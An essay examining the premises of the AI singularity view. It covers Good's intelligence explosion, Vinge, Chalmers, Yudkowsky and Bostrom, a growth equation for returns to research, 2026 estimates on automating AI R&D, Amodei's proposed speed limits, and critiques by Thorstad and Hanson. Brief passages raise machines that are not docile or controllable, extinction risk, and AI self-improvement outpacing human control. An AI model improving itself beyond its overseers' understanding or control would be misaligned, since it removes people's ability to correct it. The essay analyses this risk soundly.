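# The Assumptions Behind the Singularity View

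## What the singularity view claims and what it assumes

The singularity view holds that AI able to do research will soon bring technological change far faster than any before it. In the usual version, technology advances as much in the few years after such AI arrives as it otherwise would in centuries. The reasoning, which goes back to the 1950s, is that people use intelligence to build machines, so a machine with enough intelligence could build better machines, and those could build better ones still.

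The British statistician Irving John Good gave this reasoning its standard form. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a research lecture for IBM, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" once people had a machine good enough to design its own successor. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought this could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

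The passage that later writers quote came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Machine design is itself intellectual work, he argued, so a machine of this kind would be better at it than people are and could build successors superior to itself. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and that people would soon be far less intelligent than the machines. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

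The weak point is the word "unquestionably". Suppose each machine designs a better successor, but the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before. The machines keep improving forever, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the same objection in economic terms, arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or a scarce input holds back the whole process.

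Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to the idea. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it might arise. Researchers might build a superhuman AI, a large computer network might "wake up" together with its users, the interface between person and computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

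Vinge argues that progress would be rapid by drawing a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, because possibilities have to be tested in the real world. Humans can test possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argues that minds running such simulations at much higher speed would differ from humans as radically as humans differ from other animals, and that developments people had thought were a million years away would likely come in the next century. This argument depends on thinking being able to replace physical experiments. It often can for a proof or a piece of software, but that is far less clear for a drug or a new alloy, and much of the dispute over the singularity view is about this difference.

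The essay also describes how the forecast could fail. Some participants at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If they were right, computers at the time might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue it. The result would be a golden age but also an end of progress. Vinge did not expect any law to stop progress. He argued that each step in automation brings such a large military and economic advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else takes the step first.

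### Four meanings of "singularity"

The term "singularity" is older than Vinge's essay. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Vinge read this as a remark about ordinary progress, not superhuman minds. The term has since gained other meanings. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counts nine and notes that many writers use several at once. Four of the nine meanings matter here.

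Accelerating change is the broadest of the three schools into which Yudkowsky (2007) sorted singularity discussions. Its best-known proponent, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, argues that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so the pace keeps rising, and that when one method runs out another takes over. Yudkowsky describes the school's core claim as a modest one, that the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth, typically exponential curves that can be used for forecasting.

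Treating the singularity as a horizon of prediction is close to the opposite of extrapolating from a smooth curve. Vinge describes the singularity as the point at which "our old models must be discarded", since nobody can foresee what minds greater than their own will do. Someone who predicts arrival dates from a smooth curve and also holds that nothing beyond a certain date is foreseeable has to say where the curve stops being useful for prediction.

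The third meaning is Good's intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration that carries AI far beyond human ability. In a self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress keeps speeding up while the number of human researchers and the amount of compute (the computing power used to train AI, run it or test research ideas) stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more strictly, for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

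That stricter idea is the fourth meaning, a mathematical blow-up. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls it singular growth, meaning that in a model the quantity passes every finite level before some fixed date. Few if any proponents think infinite progress is plausible, so Sandberg regards it as a misunderstanding when critics dismiss the whole subject because nothing physical becomes infinite. Ord points out that Kurzweil himself found it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world. A model with a blow-up can still describe the years before it well, just as an exponential curve describes a bacterial population until the dish is full.

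Some quantities can even reach infinity without anything strange happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the error rate falls to zero, this average becomes infinite, but that only means the system now gets a certain kind of task right every time.

The singularity view takes its mechanism from the idea of an intelligence explosion and its result from the idea of accelerating change. It does not require that there be a point beyond which the future cannot be predicted, or that any quantity become literally infinite.

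### The five premises

Good's passage and Vinge's essay both run together several claims that can fail separately. There are five:

1. People build research-capable AI, that is, AI that can do most of the work of AI research about as well as skilled people, at no greater cost.
2. Such AI gets far more research done than people do.
3. Enough discoveries remain to be made.
4. Researchers, human or artificial, can make those discoveries fast.
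5. Humanity survives.

Building AI that can do research does not by itself greatly increase the amount of research. Even if AI matched a skilled person at equal cost, few copies might run, or regulation and slow adoption might keep people in the job. Cunningham and colleagues make this distinction by separating "automatability" from automation. The extra research could come from more copies, faster thinking or better thinking. Vinge thought better thinking mattered most. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weak superhumanity" and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, at any speed, would add up to any human insight.

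The premises that enough discoveries remain and that they can come fast each apply to two kinds of discovery. The first is improvements to AI itself, in its software and training. The second is physical discoveries, meaning new facts, materials, devices or processes that depend on the physical world and not on software alone. The premises could hold for one kind and not the other. An AI might find large gains in training methods within weeks, while better batteries need years of tests. Or AI software might be close to its limit, while most discoveries in biology remain to be made.

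How many of these premises a person must accept depends on the conclusion.

| Conclusion | Research-capable AI | Far more research | Improvements to AI, enough and fast | Physical discoveries, enough and fast | Human survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI software explodes | needed | needed | needed | not needed | not needed |
| AI explodes with the help of better chips | needed | needed | needed | needed for chips | not needed |
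| All technology advances rapidly, by way of better AI | needed | needed | needed | needed | not needed |
| People benefit from that advance | needed | needed | needed | needed | needed |

An explosion in AI software has the fewest requirements. It could happen on existing chips, without new materials or medicines, and once under way it could continue even if all humans had died. The row on chips follows a division in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In a software explosion, improvements to software alone are enough. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs better chip designs, and a "full-stack" explosion needs AI to improve chip production as well. Training a new model is the quickest of these loops, and building chip factories is the slowest. If software improvements alone turn out to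 be too weak, the argument about AI also depends on physical discovery.

The singularity view also assumes that an explosion in AI would lead to rapid advances in everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which the rest of the economy can use. Narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and AI might become very good at shortening its own training runs while remaining mediocre at work where nobody can quickly check the answer.

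Rapid progress could also come without an intelligence explosion. Research-capable AI is software that can be copied, so with enough chips, a very large AI workforce could start on physics and medicine without first making itself more intelligent. Sandberg concludes that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once mental capital can be copied. The argument for this route depends much less on the premises about improvements to AI, and almost entirely on those about physical discovery.

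Unlike the other assumptions, human survival affects whether anyone is there to enjoy the result, but not whether technology accelerates. Good and Vinge both treated survival as an open question. Good set a condition of docility, and Vinge asked in his abstract whether people can guide events so that they survive. Survival also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Vinge thought physical extinction was possible but perhaps not the scariest possibility, given how humans treat animals.

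Some writers divide the argument differently. For example, Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* uses three steps and assigns each a range of probabilities.

### The research equation

Economists have a compact way to express the premises about the amount of research and the supply of discoveries. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies, and both Ord and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI:

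dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 41% more, because many of them are pursuing the same results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, δ × L^λ / A^β. Each time the technology level doubles, the growth rate that a fixed workforce can produce is therefore divided by 2^β, which means it halves if β is 1.

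If β is above zero, a workforce of constant size therefore produces slower and slower percentage growth. To keep growth steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, and then each doubling of labour doubles the technology λ/β times. This ratio is r, the returns to research. Under steady growth, labour and cumulative research effort double at the same pace, so r is also the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative effort doubles.

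Now let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, and let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of compute. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. Labour grows in step with the technology, and putting L proportional to A into the equation gives

dA/dt = k × A^(1+λ−β)

where k collects the constants. The proportional growth rate is k × A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1, growth speeds up as the software improves, and the model blows up at a finite date. If r is exactly 1 growth is exponential. Below 1, each gain in the workforce is too small to make up for the added difficulty of the next idea, and growth slows. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. It exceeds 1 in the same cases as λ/β, though the two numbers differ.)

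Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and λ is 1. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so the pace depends heavily on β.

| β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 71% as long | about 40 months | after about 41 months |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 93% as long | about 7.5 years | after about 15 years |
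| 1 | 1 | equally long | 10 years | never |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 41% longer | about 75 years | never |

In the top row the doublings take 12 months, then 8.5, then 6, then 4.2, and the infinite series of doublings takes 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months, in total. In the bottom row they take 12 months, then 17, then 24, then 34, so efficiency keeps rising, but only roughly as the square of the time elapsed. In the row for β = 0.9, r is above 1 and efficiency still becomes infinite in a finite time, yet the first thousandfold gain takes only a quarter less time than it would under plain exponential growth. Progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, but fitting centuries of progress into a few years requires r to be well above 1 or the first doubling to be very short.

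In the top row, the equation must eventually stop matching reality, because the twentieth doubling would take about twelve hours and every round of improvement needs some minimum time to design, train and test a new system. Ord shows that singular growth is impossible unless this generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. The exponents may also change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, which could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when the neglected parts begin to limit overall progress. This version of the model also covers only growth in the number of artificial researchers, each as able as before. Ord considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making each researcher more intelligent. Nobody has a comparably well-founded model of that, partly because there is no agreed scale for measuring intelligence.

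Better physical technologies, such as batteries, do not add researchers, so there is no feedback loop and r = 1 is not a threshold. Progress depends on how much research AI contributes. If r for batteries were 0.5, a thousandfold increase in cumulative research (about ten doublings) would improve the technology 32-fold (five doublings). Whether that took three years or thirty would depend on how far the research could proceed without waiting for experiments.

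## The case that capable AI leads to an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design a better machine. Later defenders have tried to support this claim with an argument.

### Chalmers's three steps

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the reasoning out as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can see what they have to deny. He distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

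1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, a much slower timetable than most proponents expect. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. His conclusion is also weaker than the singularity view, because it would be true even if progress from AI to AI++ took forty years.

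Chalmers qualifies every premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war could do this, and so could a decision not to build such machines or a successful effort to prevent others from building them. Chalmers divides defeaters into motivational ones, where nobody wants to go on, and situational ones, where circumstances get in the way. He excludes some obstacles, because the claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it would be nearly empty. If better designs are too hard to find, for example, a premise is false. He concedes that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a reason a premise is false. This matters today because a shortage of compute is one of the main things that might stop an explosion, and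 if it counts as a defeater, the argument could remain formally intact even though no explosion happens.

Chalmers bases his case that AI will exist on the prospect of emulating the brain and on the fact that evolution produced intelligence without foresight. The step to AI+ depends on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Brain emulation may not be either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent brain. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are, because people can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm. An opponent would have to hold that humans are at or near the peak of possible intelligence, or that they can create systems as intelligent as themselves but no more so. Chalmers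 finds neither claim very plausible.

This premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010, because the leading systems come from machine learning, one of the methods he named. But it is doubtful that machine learning can be extended "easily", as the definition requires. Developers have extended it partly by using far more compute and data, and a method fits the definition less well as each extension becomes more expensive.

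The step from AI+ to AI++ restates Good's argument as a mathematical induction. If every system in the line can build a successor that improves on it by at least as much as the first AI+ improved on its creator, then enough successors add up to AI++. This assumes what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He names three ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish from one generation to the next. He replies that the thesis need only hold for one type of system over, for example, a hundred steps.

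Even then, the induction establishes only that each system can build its successor, not how long that takes. To address speed, Chalmers adds the assumption that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain. The proportionality thesis is compatible with very different timescales. Suppose the first step takes a year. If each later step takes 10% less time than the one before, a hundred steps take about ten years. If each takes 10% more, they take about 138,000 years.

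Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. It needs some capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a link between that capacity and others that people care about, such as the ability to do science. The second capacity explodes only as far as the link holds. This is the gap between "narrow" and "broad" capabilities that Cunningham and colleagues describe, and Chalmers agrees that whether the link holds is a substantive question for each capacity.

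### Yudkowsky on reinvested thinking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an extreme version of the argument in a 1996 essay, which Chalmers quotes. He supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of engineers' work, and that the engineers are AIs running on the newest chips. The first doubling then takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, the next three, and the infinite series is complete after four years. This amounts to setting β to zero in the research equation. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete.

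In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky no longer assumes the answer and instead asks what the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are. An AI uses some of its thinking to make its mind larger, faster or better designed, and the improved mind can then do more thinking, some of which can go into the next improvement. Whether the process dies out or explodes depends on how much each round adds, which is what r measures in the economists' model. Yudkowsky looks for historical evidence about the shape of the returns, without estimating a number, and proposes that each side in the dispute write down which curves it thinks that evidence rules out.

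Yudkowsky draws much of his case from human evolution. Brains use a lot of energy (a human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest), so natural selection favours a larger one only while the benefits of extra thinking outweigh the energy it uses. Hominid brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years. If the returns to more thinking had fallen steeply, this growth should have stopped early on. Throughout this time, natural selection kept testing random mutations at about the same slow pace, without using any of the intelligence it had produced. Yudkowsky infers that returns were good even when the added intelligence did not improve the design process, so a designer that grows more intelligent along with its product should do much better. He adds that human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains by biological standards, yet the two species differ enormously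 in what they can do.

The mathematics of this inference is sound. If a designer of fixed ability makes steady absolute gains, a designer whose ability grows in step with its product makes exponential gains. If the fixed designer already makes steady percentage gains, the same feedback makes ability infinite in a finite time. But nobody knows which kind of gains hominid evolution made, because brain volume is not a measure of intelligence and no other scale is available.

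Returns in evolution may also not resemble returns in AI research. Natural selection rewards reproductive success, so if early humans gained mainly by outwitting one another, slightly larger brains could have remained an advantage even as they added less and less absolute ability. And much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from language, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned. A species can acquire language only once, so that gap may be a poor guide to what the next equal improvement would bring.

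### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), put the same question as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement requires. At first the effort comes from the project's own staff and from researchers elsewhere. Bostrom expects it to rise when a system looks promising, because the system will attract money and talent. The system later reaches what he calls the crossover, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than people do. From then on, each gain in its intelligence also adds to the effort.

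Bostrom expects recalcitrance to be high for some routes to greater intelligence, such as better education or drugs that improve the brain, but he gives several reasons why it might be low for AI. A project might lack only one crucial insight, and its system might leap ahead once someone found it. An AI that can read with understanding could quickly absorb most of what people have written. If the software came late, enough computers could already exist to run it much faster or in many copies, which Bostrom calls a hardware overhang. He also thinks that the gap between a dull person and a genius, which looks large to humans, may be tiny on the scale of possible minds, so an AI could pass through the whole human range quickly. He concludes that if a takeoff happens, it will probably be explosive.

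If the system does all the work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, constant recalcitrance produces exponential growth, which is the case r = 1 in the research equation. Growth is faster than exponential only if recalcitrance falls as the system improves. Constant recalcitrance would still allow dramatic growth if it were very low. A system that doubled every month would improve about 4,000-fold in a year.

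Bostrom's reasons mostly support an early period of low recalcitrance. An AI can gain the knowledge in the world's libraries only once, and a project can put idle computers to work only until none are idle. These sources of improvement make a large jump plausible, but they run out, and whether improvement stays easy afterwards depends on how many better designs remain and how hard they are to find.

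### The case in 2026

By 2026, defenders of the argument included people who run AI companies, and they could cite data on AI research instead of fossils and thought experiments. The fullest statement is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. They focus on software, where the feedback loop is fastest.

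Chan and colleagues propose a version of Good's loop with a growing workforce of AI researchers. They estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a stated range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert will need no more computing power than today's systems. If that holds, the estimate quantifies Bostrom's hardware overhang. The paper gives less support to his picture of a single missing insight, because it describes the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady.

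A larger workforce does not speed up progress if the work gets harder just as fast. The paper uses r to compare these two effects, and progress accelerates only if r is above 1. A study of three areas of AI research by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying exponents, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

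These figures show both how strong the case is and how far it falls short of the singularity view. Nine doublings would take about 40 months at today's pace, so completing them in 17 months would save less than two years. The formula then puts infinitely many further doublings into roughly the next two months, which no real research programme could achieve. Centuries' worth of progress would therefore have to happen in the part of the curve where the formula is least reliable. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 and that infinite progress is impossible, and they do not know how far AI can go before it reaches such limits.

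The estimates of r are uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90% credible interval includes values below 1. The estimated λ of 1.40 is also odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues expect additional researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. A likely reason is that compute grew quickly over the same years, and they warn that some of the gains attributed to research may have come from compute. If so, the true r on a fixed stock of chips is lower. Other omissions could make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and they treat a cleverer researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones.

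Chan and colleagues then consider what else could hold the loop back:

- **Compute for experiments.** If testing ideas takes proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Whether it does is unclear, because small experiments sometimes predict large-scale results well.
- **Data.** The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the results. AI research shares some of this advantage, and biology has less of it.
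- **Tasks that AI cannot do.** A theoretical model shows that fast enough automation can overcome them, but nobody has measured which tasks will remain or how much they matter.
- **Waiting time.** A training run can take three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model in the meantime, but how much this helps is unknown.

The paper therefore claims only that there is a coherent route to an explosion, that this route is consistent with the evidence, and that the possibility is serious enough to prepare for. Chan and colleagues say that productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, though they are probably getting close. They also allow that even superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology in general, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*,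 a short summary of the paper for policymakers, omits some of this caution. It describes diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks as frictions that the loop could overcome, but leaves out the unresolved question about compute.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He calls this recursive self-improvement and thinks it is starting across the industry. He believes that, if left unchecked, it could proceed faster than people can learn to understand and control the systems, so he wants companies to slow down while safety work catches up. Sam Altman, who heads the rival company OpenAI, agreed the same day that the industry needs to "pace the frontier", Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic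 CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*.

Amodei can see work inside Anthropic that outsiders cannot, so his testimony deserves weight, but it does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Adding AI labour to a research programme speeds it up even if r is well below 1, just as hiring people does, and the companies have also kept adding chips. The word "singularity" is sometimes used loosely enough to cover this kind of speedup. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that leading AI developers said in August 2026 that their technology had arrived at the singularity, which the article defines as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. AI meets that definition if it is of some help in AI research.

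In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. The law would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to a Reuters report relayed in Parekh's (2026) newsletter post *AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Over six generations of models, the number he uses for illustration, Anthropic's waits would total only 84 days, compared with roughly a year to a year and a half under the proposed law.

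In Chalmers's terms, such a limit is a defeater that people choose. A fixed wait between generations also stops the generation time from shrinking to zero, which by Ord's result rules out singular growth. An explosion would still be possible, because a few generations with large enough gains could carry AI far beyond human ability.

### What the evidence has to decide

The arguments from Chalmers to Amodei agree on the loop and differ in what they ask a reader to take on trust.

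| Argument | Step that carries the weight | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Each more intelligent system can design a proportionately better successor, and do so quickly | Whether the work behind each new generation grows faster than the ability of the AI doing it |
| Yudkowsky | The good returns to thinking in human evolution carry over to AI research | Measurements of returns in AI research itself |
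| Bostrom | Recalcitrance stays low after the first easy gains | How the cost of further gains changes as AI improves |
| Chan and colleagues | r stays above 1 when AI does the research and the stock of compute is fixed | Experiments that separate the effect of research from the effect of more compute |
| Amodei | The recent speed-up comes mainly from AI's own contribution and feeds on itself | Company records of progress alongside research staff, AI labour and compute |

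## The case against an explosion, and the view that progress speeds up without one

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, gives the most detailed reply to Chalmers and Bostrom in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and disputes only how fast it would grow from there. An explosion requires growth to keep accelerating while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, but rapid growth often levels off long before that. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

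### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He finds it implausible that machines will surpass people by as much as people surpass mice, so he expects defenders of the claim to do more than show that nothing rules it out. This argument sets a standard of evidence but is not evidence about AI. Someone who finds the claim more plausible at the outset will need less convincing.

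He then argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easiest ones are found first. In chip-making, for example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad adds that the difficulty lies in the problems rather than the researchers, so artificial researchers would face it too.

He is right about that, but the research equation already includes this effect as β, and an explosion requires only that r stay above 1. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times over those years, while research effort on chips rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. If twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, r for chips was about 5, and a closed loop with that r would accelerate sharply. Chips never formed a closed loop, because better chips did not produce more chip engineers. Falling research productivity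 therefore does not defeat the argument by itself, because the outcome depends on how fast productivity falls in AI research.

His next reason is bottlenecks. If engineers speed up the steps that take nine-tenths of a program's running time but cannot speed up the rest, the program can never run more than ten times as fast. The slowest part of the process, such as mining materials, building factories or generating electricity, would similarly limit how fast AI could improve itself. Bottlenecks need not be permanent, because researchers can sometimes find a method that avoids the slow step. A tenfold speedup would also still be enormous by ordinary standards, so bottlenecks count against an explosion much more than against acceleration.

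His fourth reason is physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and each new generation of chip factories costs more than the last. Defenders accept that such limits mean growth must end, but the limits don't show whether it will end near human ability or far above it. They also matter less for software that improves while running on existing chips.

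Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to improve it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in compute brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

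How serious this problem is depends partly on the scale of measurement. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. The workforce version of the argument also largely avoids the problem, because it requires more artificial researchers, not smarter ones. Thorstad's point is much stronger against Chalmers and Bostrom, whose arguments depend on intelligence itself continuing to rise.

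### His replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

To support his proportionality thesis, Chalmers suggests that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that large returns continue through many rounds of improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with the ability to design machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, and it is doubtful that his machines could design anything.

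These replies refute the example, but they do not show that the proportionality thesis is false, because Thorstad has no observations from the later rounds either.

Thorstad considers several reasons Bostrom gives for expecting low recalcitrance. He finds better brain emulations, more reading and faster hardware plausible, but sees nothing to show that these improvements would be large and sustained enough for an explosion. The Library of Congress, for instance, is already part of humanity's shared knowledge, and that knowledge "has only taken us so far". (This comparison is weaker than it looks, since no person has read more than a tiny part of the library.) Thorstad thinks Bostrom's other suggestions, a single brilliant software insight or a sudden shift to general reasoning, merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

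The most technical of these disputes concerns Bostrom's reading of history. Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while the effort going into it stays roughly constant. Its recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, must then fall in inverse proportion to its capacity. Once the system supplies the effort itself, its growth rate is proportional to the square of its capacity, and in Bostrom's illustration its capacity becomes infinite after 18 months. Thorstad objects that the effort behind better hardware rose eighteen-fold, and he concludes that recalcitrance went up.

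The correction is sound, but the conclusion does not follow from it alone. Bostrom measures recalcitrance per unit of improvement, and each doubling adds more units than the one before. With the chip figures above, growth would be roughly proportional to capacity to the power of 1.8 instead of 2, and any power above 1 still leads to infinite capacity in a finite time. Thorstad's reply to Bostrom therefore depends on his further claim that intelligence lags far behind hardware, which he needs to show that recalcitrance rises.

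Thorstad says his reasons put the burden of proof on defenders of an explosion but do not prove one impossible. He makes a good case that Chalmers and Bostrom had not met it. The estimates of r that Chan and colleagues use are an attempt to meet it with measurements, so they are now a more important target for sceptics than Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments.

### Hanson on many small improvements

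The economist Robin Hanson doubts that an explosion would happen in one place. He debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008, and they later turned the exchange into a book. Yudkowsky expected what he called "FOOM", a fast and local jump in ability. He defined it in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* as a scenario where one AI would, within weeks or hours, become far more intelligent than anything else around, and could then quickly deliver technology that would take people decades.

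In the scenario Hanson describes in his book *The Age of Em* (reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*), a small team with resources that are tiny on a world scale finds one big innovation in software architecture and uses it to pull ahead. Hanson thinks this is a mistaken view of how technology improves. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he describes intelligence as a collection of many tools, none of them fully general, which improves through many small steps. In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he writes that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. He thinks most software ideas had to wait until hardware became cheap enough to run them.

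He made an earlier version of this argument in a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted on a mailing list. If half a dozen insights accounted for most progress in AI, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at programming AI as the experts. Since that is far from true, he concluded, most of the progress must come from small insights that take years to accumulate.

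Recent history fits Hanson's picture fairly well, as progress has been steady and has involved several large companies rather than one small team. But progress in a narrow field can still be sudden. AlphaGo Zero, which had a simpler design than its predecessor, played Go far better than any human after three days of playing against itself. Go is unusual because a computer can immediately determine who has won.

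If progress consists of many small improvements, one brilliant idea is less likely to cause an explosion, but a huge workforce is no less likely to cause one. Millions of artificial researchers could look for small improvements in parallel. How well that works depends on how often they duplicate each other's results, which λ measures.

In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson predicts that if past trends continue, the world economy will enter a transition to much faster growth sometime in the next few centuries. The transition would last about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months. He bases this on two earlier jumps in the growth rate. By his estimate, the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years since industrialisation. If it doubled every three months, it would grow as much in two and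 a half years as it would in 150 years at the current rate. Such growth is close to the outcome the singularity view predicts, but spread across the whole economy. Hanson's prediction also weakens Thorstad's claim that such growth is implausible from the outset, though two past jumps are very little to extrapolate from.

### Doubts about intelligence itself

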